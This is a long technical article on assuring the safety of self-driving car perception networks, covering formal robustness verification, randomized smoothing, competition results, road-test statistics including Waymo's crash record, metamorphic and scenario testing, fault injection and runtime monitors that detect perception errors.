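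The verifier's range is too wide, but it contains the true value. A method is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it can also prove every true one. Simple bound propagation is sound but incomplete, so its failure to prove robustness is not evidence that a network is fragile.

Better verifiers carry formulas forward as well as ranges. In the example, they would add the coefficients of h, get zero, and find the exact answer of 0.1. They still lose precision at any ReLU whose input can be positive or negative. If x1 − x2 ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, a common method replaces the ReLU's bent graph with a triangle that encloses it. When x1 − x2 is 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.15. These errors grow as they pass through later layers.

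Branch-and-bound reduces the error by dividing the problem. Cutting each of the two input ranges into five gives 25 small boxes. Within each box h varies by at most 0.08, so the margin 0.1 + h − h lies between 0.02 and 0.18, and the proof succeeds. Cutting 2,700 pixel ranges this way would produce far too many boxes, so verifiers for image networks often split on the ReLUs instead, with one case for a positive input and another for a negative one.

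Exact solvers treat every such choice as a yes-or-no variable and search for a combination that changes the label. With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2^n combinations, although a good solver can rule out most of them in groups. Given enough time, an exact solver will find either a proof or a counterexample. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units. Even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

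### Adding noise on purpose

Cohen and colleagues took a different approach that works for networks of any size. They add random noise to an image many times, run the original classifier on each noisy copy, and choose the label that comes up most often. The result is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the original classifier gives the winning label on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every change smaller than

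R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula comes from the worst case, a straight boundary between two labels. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the correct side, the original image is σ Φ⁻¹(p) away from that boundary.

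With σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, the radius R is about 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by about 0.003, which is less than one grey level out of 255. A sticker that covers 2% of the image and changes the values there by 200 grey levels produces a change of size about 43, which is 37 times the radius.

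Obtaining the guarantee also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a smoothed classifier labelled 57% of images correctly and had a guaranteed radius of at least 1.0 on only 37%.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the guarantee is statistical. Researchers estimate p from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit. If all 100 copies in a sample get the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.933, and R is 0.75 for σ = 0.5. If all 10,000 copies in a larger sample agree, the limit is 0.9993 and R is 1.60. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that the method usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that typically fewer than 0.1% of images are wrongly certified. At 10,000 runs per frame, a camera that takes 20 frames a second would require 200,000 runs per second.

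A carmaker could calculate R in a laboratory before the car goes on sale, but the guarantee would apply only to the smoothed classifier. If the car saves time by running the original network once on each clean frame, R does not apply to that network's output.

*LipNeXt* avoids sampling by using networks whose output can change only a limited amount for a given change in the input. Its guarantee therefore has no statistical uncertainty from sampling, and the method scales to models with a billion parameters. But engineers have to design the network this way from the start, so the method doesn't help with a detector already in a car.

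### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

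Several of the problems involve images, and some are related to driving. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five sets of them.

| Task | Network size (parameters) | Permitted changes | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel value, ε from 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Detecting objects with a reduced YOLO | Not stated clearly | Pixel values, ε not stated | 66 | 0 | 6 |
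| Judging the distance to a vehicle in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million | Distance and four numbers that control the scene | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Naming indoor objects as the camera moves | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Very small shifts and rotations | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Naming objects in photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values, ε not stated | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The traffic-sign result is the most worrying. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, although two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The cases were split evenly among ε values of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in grey levels. Since 27 cases had an ε of 5 or more, at least nine of the 36 counterexamples changed no value by more than 3, a difference few people would notice.

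These networks are unusual because their designers reduced most of the weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power. A verifier might do better on an ordinary sign classifier. The sample is also small, with three images per network.

VGG-16 is about a hundred times larger, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's size, how it was trained and which input changes are permitted. A proof about one altered pixel in a huge network may be much easier than a proof about every pixel in a small one. The 18 proofs are hard to interpret without knowing ε, and VGG-16 is a general image classifier, not part of a car. The networks for the driving tasks had up to 68 million parameters, but Ladner and colleagues do not break down the eight proofs by network size.

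The YOLO result is encouraging, but the claim requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the right object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy it and also report a pedestrian who isn't there. The input was also small, at 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values. A full camera frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 770 times as many.

Engineers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, labelled 83.5% of images correctly. For an ε of 2 grey levels, it was both correct and provably robust on 66.0% of all images. For an ε of 8, the two figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. The ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the same collection labelled 95.3% of images correctly. A carmaker would have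 to decide whether a guarantee against tiny changes was worth so many extra mistakes on clean images.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted no incorrect results for Vibecheck, one for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early prototype whose developer blamed a late bug in reporting counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that other software can check. Such proofs would suit a safety case, since an assessor would no longer have to trust the verifier.

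### From a proved label to a safe car

Suppose a verifier proves that a car's sign classifier is locally robust, with ε = 8, on every image in a test set. To conclude that the car will obey speed limits, a safety team needs five more premises:

- The network read the starting images correctly.
- The permitted changes include those that occur on the road.
- The starting images represent what the car will meet.
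- The car runs the network that the team verified.
- A correct reading leads to the correct speed.

A network can be locally robust and still be wrong. In the sunlit-sign example, a verifier might prove that the network reads 50 for every pixel change within ε = 8, which would only show that the mistake is stable. Researchers avoid this by counting a test image only if the network is both correct and provably robust on it. Checking correctness this way requires a human label, which a car doesn't have for the signs it sees on the road.

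Even a large set of starting images leaves many similar images uncovered. A car may record 75 frames as it approaches a single sign, and each needs its own proof. At the competition's limit of 480 seconds per traffic-sign problem, the 75 proofs could take ten hours. A second approach half a metre further to the left would produce different images, and the existing proofs would not cover most of them. Even a one-pixel shift changes pixel values along the edge of a numeral by more than the norm bound allows. If 95% of a random sample of sign images are provably robust, the team can estimate that about 95% of similar images would be too. This estimate is statistical, not proven, and its accuracy depends on how well the sample represents those images.

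Global robustness is a stronger property that covers every pair of nearby images in a region. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as much harder to prove and notes that existing methods were limited to small, simple networks. A classifier cannot have this property everywhere, since its label must change somewhere between an image of a clear 3 and an image of a clear 8. Global robustness makes more sense for a network that outputs a number, such as a distance.

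The verified network may also differ from the one in the car. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while chips round their results. Ladner and colleagues found that this caused problems even in a competition, because small differences in rounding can make a counterexample near the boundary between two labels appear or disappear. They kept the software versions the same to make the results repeatable. A carmaker that compresses the network to fit a cheaper chip, or retrains it after release, needs a new proof.

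### Choosing changes that happen on a road

The glare on the sign is far outside ε = 8. Raising ε until the set includes the glare wouldn't help, because the set would then also include a vast number of images that look like nothing on a road, and the network would almost certainly get some of them wrong.

Some researchers therefore describe the change by its physical cause. The indoor task in the competition covers camera movement, with shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimetres between frames at 20 frames a second, roughly 70,000 times the smallest of these shifts. The movements are probably so small partly because the benchmark converts each one into a range for every pixel, which admits many images that no camera movement would produce. Another task covers handwritten digits that slant to one side. Several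 tools settled all 72 cases, proving robustness in 64 and finding counterexamples in eight. Researchers have also extended smoothing to geometric changes, and *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) is an attempt to cover changes defined by their meaning.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied the idea to weather and light. They used the CARLA simulator to record the same view in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined every image between the two:

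x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier had to handle one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixel values. It divided the range of s into 16 parts and calculated how much the steering could change in each.

Mixing a clear image with a foggy one does not necessarily show what thinner fog looks like. The team first tried a standard physical formula for fog, which produced images fairly close to the simulator's. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to those images than to the simulator's fog, so they abandoned the formula. A set of changes that looks realistic to an engineer may therefore still be the wrong set for the network. The team left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

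### From steering error to lane departure

Ghalan and colleagues also connected their proofs to the car's motion. They trained four end-to-end steering networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs, two for a simulated highway and two for a city road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other in all four conditions.

The simulated car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. If it travels at speed v with wheelbase L, and a steering error of Δδ (in radians) lasts for T seconds, it moves sideways by about

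v² T² Δδ / (2L)

At 20 mph, with T set to 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. The researchers took this as the limit and used the verifier to check whether fog, darkness or low sun could shift the average steering over a lap by more than that. They also ran every network in the simulator with each condition at full strength. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the shift is zero by definition.

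| | Car stayed in its lane | Car left its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier proved the limit | 5 | 0 |
| Verifier did not prove it | 2 | 5 |

The car stayed in its lane in every case the verifier had approved. It also drove safely in two cases without a proof. In those cases, the verifier had checked harsher conditions than the test used, because it allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to change independently at 133 points along the road.

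The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose T from the highway drives, so the highway results are not an independent check. On the city road, the network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun. Yet the calculated average shift in those conditions was only 69% of the limit for fog and 37% for low sun. The network failed verification because weaker versions of the same conditions produced shifts above the limit. Ghalan and colleagues present these as failures hidden between the test cases, but they don't explain why the car left its lane at full strength.

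Averaging is a more likely cause, because a drift to the left on one stretch cancels a drift to the right on another, although either could take the car out of its lane. The calculation also uses images recorded at fixed positions, so it leaves out what the camera would see once the car had started to drift. The correct results in these two cases are therefore weak evidence that the same limit would work on other roads.

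### Proving perception and braking together

A closed-loop proof includes those new views. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and covers every image the camera might record, every output the network might give and every resulting movement. The process then repeats from the new positions, and the errors in the bounds accumulate with each step.

In 2021, Wang, Huang and colleagues could demonstrate the two halves only separately. They bounded the output of a small network that told odd handwritten digits from even ones, and they showed how to prove an electric motor's controller safe using a stated limit on perception error, which engineers call a perception contract. With an error of up to 0.05 in the estimated speed and current, they proved three of four controllers safe over 15 steps. When they raised the limit to 0.1 for one of those three, the proof failed.

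In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed perception and braking together for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. No formula gives the image a real camera would record at each distance, so a third network, called a surrogate, generates the images. They divided all starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and tried to prove for each cell that the car always stops in time.

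| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

This is a large advance on an earlier method, which left 38% of the greyscale cells unresolved. Many of the collisions have nothing to do with perception. At the strongest braking in the model, 7.93 metres per second squared, a car needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. No controller could therefore stop in time from about 32% of the starting conditions, and the greyscale collisions affect 35% of the cells.

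The proof holds for images that the surrogate can generate, so it does not cover a sticker or a streak of glare on the obstacle if the surrogate never generates one. Akinwande and colleagues trained their colour surrogate on simulated images with varied lighting and weather, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. The proof is stricter than it needs to be in one respect, because it allows the lighting and weather to change completely from one frame to the next.

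More accurate networks can also be harder to prove safe. With ten GPU-hours for each network, the researchers proved 120 cells safe for a simple perception network with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, but only ten for a larger network with an average error of 0.17 metres. A carmaker that insisted on a proof might have to use the less accurate network.

Other teams accept a weaker guarantee so that they can handle larger networks. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines formal analysis of the car's movement with a probabilistic guarantee, and includes tests of lane following on a physical vehicle. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Păsăreanu (2025) measures how often a network errs in each environmental condition and uses those rates to bound the probability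 that the whole system fails, however conditions change along the way. The bound depends on recorded images for each condition, so it doesn't cover conditions that nobody recorded.

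## What road tests and simulation can show

A proof covers only the input changes specified in advance, and a car on a public road may encounter others. Tests that sample ordinary driving can estimate how often a car crashes, if it drives far enough. Other tests search for failures by altering camera images or simulating difficult scenes. Such a search may find in an afternoon an error that would appear once in several years of ordinary driving, but it does not give a crash rate because engineers choose the scenes for their difficulty.

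### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If this chance is 5%, then np = ln 20, which is about 3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test programme of n miles ends without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n deaths per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such programmes would end without a death.

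Human drivers set a demanding benchmark. The US had 1.19 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). To show that a self-driving car's rate is below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need about 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles, because the 3 in that calculation would become 4.74.

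Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. The required distance without a death also increases as human driving gets safer. The US rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, and showing that self-driving cars match it would take about 294 million miles without a death.

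The number of miles needed also depends on what an assessor believes beforehand. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far a car must drive without a death before an assessor can be 95% sure that its rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double the first assessor's starting odds of 9 to 1 but multiply the second's odds of 1 to 9 by 171.

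That initial confidence must come from sources such as simulation or design checks. If the simulation was poor, the assessor will stop the road test too early.

### New software, new places and chosen inputs

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but retraining a network can change the rate. If a fleet drives 250 million miles over ten software releases, each release gets about 25 million miles, enough to show only that its rate is below 12 deaths per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a first approximation in some cases, such as when most of the safety comes from a simpler backup system that does not change.

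Miles driven in one city are weak evidence of how a car will handle another city's signs, weather and driving habits. Even in the same city, a good average can hide a rare problem. Suppose a car meets a certain combination of low sun and wet sign once every 10 million miles, or 25 times in 250 million miles. If it reads the sign correctly every time, the rule of three shows only that it misreads such signs less than about 12% of the time.

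Road tests are also weak evidence about how a car handles inputs that someone chooses deliberately. If a pattern of marks that confuses the car occurs naturally once in a billion miles, a test of 250 million miles has a 78% chance of missing it, but an attacker could reproduce it at will.

Companies that test with safety drivers also count how often the driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues warn that this count is a poor measure of safety because it falls both when the software improves and when drivers stop noticing its mistakes.

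### The robotaxi record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for crashes not reported to the police.

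| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have been in about 93. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear crashes that caused injuries. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these, while human drivers would have been in about 169.

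This is the company's own analysis, but the crash reports behind it are public, and an outside study of an earlier period reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an institute funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate rates for them.

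The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says nobody has the mileage figures needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The record therefore shows an improvement on current traffic, which is an easier standard to meet than the careful and competent driver in the UN rules. An insurance study that Waymo cites compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by humans and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles.

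Waymo's total has passed 250 million miles, but it does not meet the rule of three for deaths. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it has too few miles to compare deaths alone. Its cars also drove those miles using many software releases, and the national death rate includes deaths on freeways and country roads.

Waymo's record puts a limit on the harm from perception errors. The published figures imply about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even if perception errors caused all three, the 95% upper limit, assuming a constant rate, would be about 2.9 such crashes per 100 million miles, while human drivers have about 21 serious crashes from all causes. The true number of serious crashes may be slightly higher because Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it gets the police report.

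These crash figures are good evidence about ordinary driving in five urban areas without much snow. They are much weaker evidence about how often the cars misperceive something, because most errors do not end in a crash. For example, robotaxis in Texas illegally passed stopped school buses, but the figures include those incidents only if the cars hit something.

### Changing the picture but not the right answer

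Engineers who do not want to wait for a difficult sign can alter a recorded image and run the network on it. To mark the result, though, they need to know the right answer, and nobody can say exactly how many degrees a car should steer in each of thousands of images. Metamorphic testing gets around this problem by comparing two outputs. The tester chooses a change T that should not alter the right action, such as making the image a little darker, and checks whether

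|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x, and δ is a tolerance for harmless differences. If the network steers 2 degrees left on the original image and 9 degrees left on the darker one, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can find this problem without labelling either image. But a network that misreads the sunlit sign as 50 both before and after the change passes the test.

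DeepTest, an influential early tool from 2018, applied blur, rotation, brightness changes and imitation rain and fog to road images. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, point out that such tools tested networks on stored images, which is a poor way to find failures of a whole driving system. They also doubt that rotated or slanted images resemble anything a car would meet.

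For their own study, they collected 38 kinds of perturbation from published research and kept 32. They tested one network that labels every pixel in a street scene and another that steers and controls speed. The driving network drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with each perturbation at five strengths, for a total of 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator. Without perturbations, the car completed every road.

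| Perturbation | Overlap between predicted and true labels (1 is perfect) | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Grainy (Poisson) noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

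Snow barely affected the labels but stopped the car on most of the Udacity roads. Noise had a large effect on the labels and little effect on the driving. A team that tested only the labelling network would therefore have worried about noise, when snow was the bigger problem for the driving network.

The researchers then retrained both networks on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather that the retraining had not included. The share of roads the car completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. The largest reported gain was under a dark sky, from 5% to 85%, but the seven failures listed for the original network suggest that the 5% should be about 50%. The car also wandered more within its lane in most conditions.

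Some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than from the perturbations. The retraining data included new roads and scenes as well as perturbations, and both retrained networks also did better in clear conditions. Retraining a third network on the same roads without perturbations would have separated the two effects.

### Who decides that a change is harmless?

Lambertenghi and colleagues chose image changes by eye, discarding those that seemed to make the image unsuitable for driving, such as turning the road upside down. To set the maximum strength of each change, they increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, then went back one step. A failure at that strength is less troubling than a failure on an image that looks normal, since a person might also struggle to drive with the distorted image.

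Whether testers should judge a change harmless also depends on the task. Swapping the colours in an image may be harmless on an empty road, but it could turn a red traffic light green. A tester who treats the swap as harmless everywhere will count it as an error when the car follows the altered light.

The more serious problem is that the list includes only perturbations someone has already thought of. The researchers stopped looking for new ones when ten papers in a row had added none, which is a sensible way to cover the literature. But if a network relies on a faint pattern in the coating of road signs, and nobody suspects that coatings matter, no metamorphic test will vary them.

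Automated search can find some dangerous scenes that engineers would overlook. A program can vary the sun, weather and traffic in a simulator, keep the scenes in which the car came closest to a collision, and vary those further. It doesn't select scenes by how difficult they look, so it may try a combination that an engineer would dismiss, such as light rain with the sun at one particular height. Ten settings with ten values each give ten billion combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take over 300 years, so concentrating on near misses can save a great deal of work.

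But the program can vary only what engineers have built into the simulator. If every simulated sign has the same coating, the search cannot reveal that coatings matter. People also have to review the failures it finds, and they may dismiss a real fault because the scene looks too ordinary to explain it. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the car may be safe or the program may have missed the conditions that make it fail.

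### Scenarios and coverage

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a situation, such as a cyclist crossing behind a parked van, and run it with different speeds, positions and lighting. They use a coverage measure to track how much of the planned range of conditions they have tested.

Suppose a team lists five heights of the sun, four kinds of weather, four speeds and three sign conditions. There are 240 combinations, but 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values. The team could then report 100% pairwise coverage after running 8% of the combinations. The tests might still miss a failure that happens only when low sun, a wet road and a faded sign occur together.

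Another measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's units that the test images activate. It can reveal that the images are too uniform, but a network can activate every unit and still give wrong answers. Any coverage figure also depends on what the team chose to count. If the team's list includes "day" and "night" but not the height of the sun, coverage can reach 100% without one test of the sunlit sign.

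### Injecting false perceptions

Engineers can also skip the image and feed a perception error directly to the part of the car that plans its movements. This is a form of fault injection, in which testers introduce an error on purpose to see how it affects the rest of the system. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes a framework that injects six kinds of false perception, called hallucinations.

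In their simulation, a car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. The researchers ran it 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them. The odds of a collision were about three times higher with the errors, and the share of runs ending in a collision rose from just over 1% to about 4%.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without injection |
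|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| A vehicle appears that is not there | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Effects varied widely within each type. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision, but one of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. Shifting the vehicles' apparent positions by 25 degrees in one direction multiplied the odds by seven, while the same shift in the other direction had no significant effect. All the traffic came from the left, so a different junction could reverse that result.

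The ranking also reflects how often the researchers injected each error. They set the probability at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. In half of the conditions, the software made one random draw at the start to decide whether the run would include an error, so many runs in the "injected" group contained no false perception. At 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision were no higher than normal, but at 50% they were 8.5 times higher.

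The results for near misses are harder to believe. The average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 metres to 7.02 metres with injections, which Nascimento and colleagues interpret as hidden risk. But it fell by 1.62 metres even when the probability of an error was 1%. In the conditions with a single draw, only about 18% of runs would have contained an error, yet the average fell by 1.73 metres. If the other 82% had been like the normal runs, the errors would have had to reduce the distance by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the normal average of 8.62 metres. Something else must have differed between the two groups of runs. The collision results do not have this problem, because collisions rose with the probability of an error.

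As with STPA, the team can find out which perception errors its planner tolerates, and fix the planner, without knowing everything that causes those errors.

Fault injection does not show how often the errors it injects happen in practice. If a car misses a vehicle at one junction in 100,000, and a tenth of those misses lead to a collision, there will be one such collision per million junctions on average. Simulation can estimate the share of misses that lead to a collision, but the rate of misses has to be measured on real roads. Random injection may also get the timing wrong, because errors with a common cause, such as low sun, tend to cluster. The method is hard to apply to an end-to-end model that does not produce a list of vehicles to alter.

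### From the simulator to the road

A failure in simulation may come from the simulator. In the perturbation study, with snow added, the car completed 96% of the roads in one simulator and 30% in the other, a gap far too large to be chance. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably because Udacity models tyre grip, while Donkey Car moves the vehicle more directly. But they had also trained a separate network for each simulator, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the physics. Donkey Car simulates a real one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car, but the study used only the simulated version.

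Errors in the simulated images matter too. In the verification work, a steering network overreacted to fog drawn with a standard formula. A simulator can also hide a failure by leaving out its cause, such as a scratched lens or a worn sensor. Nascimento and colleagues avoid the question of image quality by starting from the simulator's own record of where everything is, but they then have to assume what the perception errors look like.

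Companies can bring simulations closer to real driving by reconstructing actual crashes. Waymo did this with fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are relevant to speeding and inattention, but they provide little evidence about errors that only software makes, because a sign that software misreads but people read easily would rarely contribute to a crash between human drivers.

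A more direct check is to stage the same scenes on a test track, including ones the car passed in simulation. Suppose engineers repeat 50 simulated failures and 50 simulated passes on the track, and the real car fails in 30 of the first group and two of the second. The simulator would be a good tool for finding faults, since most of the failures it predicted also happened on the track. But a simulated pass would be wrong 4% of the time, and the UN requirement for credible simulations leaves open whether that is good enough.

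## What on-board monitors and redundant sensors can catch

Some perception errors will get past every proof and test. If no person notices them on the road, the car has to detect them itself or stay safe despite them. A runtime monitor is software that checks during driving whether perception output can be trusted. Other methods are meant to keep the car safe even when that output is wrong, by adding a second sensor, a margin for error or a simple rule that overrides the planner.

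A monitor has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, because the car has no right answer to compare the output with. These signs are low confidence, unfamiliar input, disagreement between two sources, and physically implausible output.

### Signs of trouble

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence score is low. It would have missed the sunlit sign, which the software classified as 50 with 84% confidence. It also fails when a detector misses a pedestrian altogether, because then there is no box and no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) used the highest score in each scene to predict whether a lidar detector had missed something, and the result was worse than guessing. This is probably because detectors miss more in crowded scenes, which also contain more objects that are easy to detect.

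Uncertainty estimation replaces the single score with a spread of answers. Engineers can train several networks for the same task and compare their answers. They can also train one Bayesian network, in which each weight is a range of likely values, and run it repeatedly with different weights drawn from those ranges. If the answers for a speed limit sign are 50, 30, 50 and 80, the disagreement is a warning that the reading may be wrong. But if all the versions learned from signs photographed at midday, they may all misread a sign as 50 in low sun, and their agreement would hide the error. Setting the system to warn at smaller disagreements would also raise alarms for signs that are merely far away.

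Out-of-distribution detection flags input that is unlike the training data. In one version, the monitor measures the distance between the values that an inner layer of the network produces for an image and those it produces for the nearest training images. This method can flag a bus in a new colour even though the network recognises it correctly, and miss an ordinary-looking scene that the network gets wrong.

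Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, showed that a detector's failure to find people may have little to do with how unfamiliar an image is. Their detector found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 everyday photographs. They then tested several monitors that rejected images, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With each of three standard checks for unfamiliar input, the detector still found only about 65% of the people in the remaining images. With a monitor trained to predict missed people, it found 84.5%. That advantage nearly disappeared on cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unusual images, where the figure averaged 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for the best standard check. A car also can't skip the situations in which a monitor rejects images, so it needs some other way to drive through them.

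A common test of these checks is a poor guide to how they would work in a car. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses road scenes from the BDD100K collection as familiar input. Its unfamiliar input is photographs containing none of the objects the detector was trained to recognize. The test counts every detection in a road scene as familiar, even a wrong one, so a monitor that flagged a misread road sign would score lower.

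Unfamiliar-input checks are particularly weak at detecting small changes. When Sahu and colleagues tried one on their disturbed camera images, it separated blurred images from clean ones but did not separate images with numerically small perturbations. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) also reports that degraded images become easier to separate as the degradation grows. These checks therefore tend to work best on changes that a person looking at the image would also notice.

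A monitor can also compare two sources that ought to agree. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compared the output of an object detector with that of a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and six match in position and label, the matching shares are 0.6 and 0.75. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of these shares, 0.67, and a low score triggers an alarm.

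The researchers tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 road images and on altered versions, each designed to fool one model. An altered image had more than an 85% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a clean one for every pair, and a 99.9% chance for the best pair.

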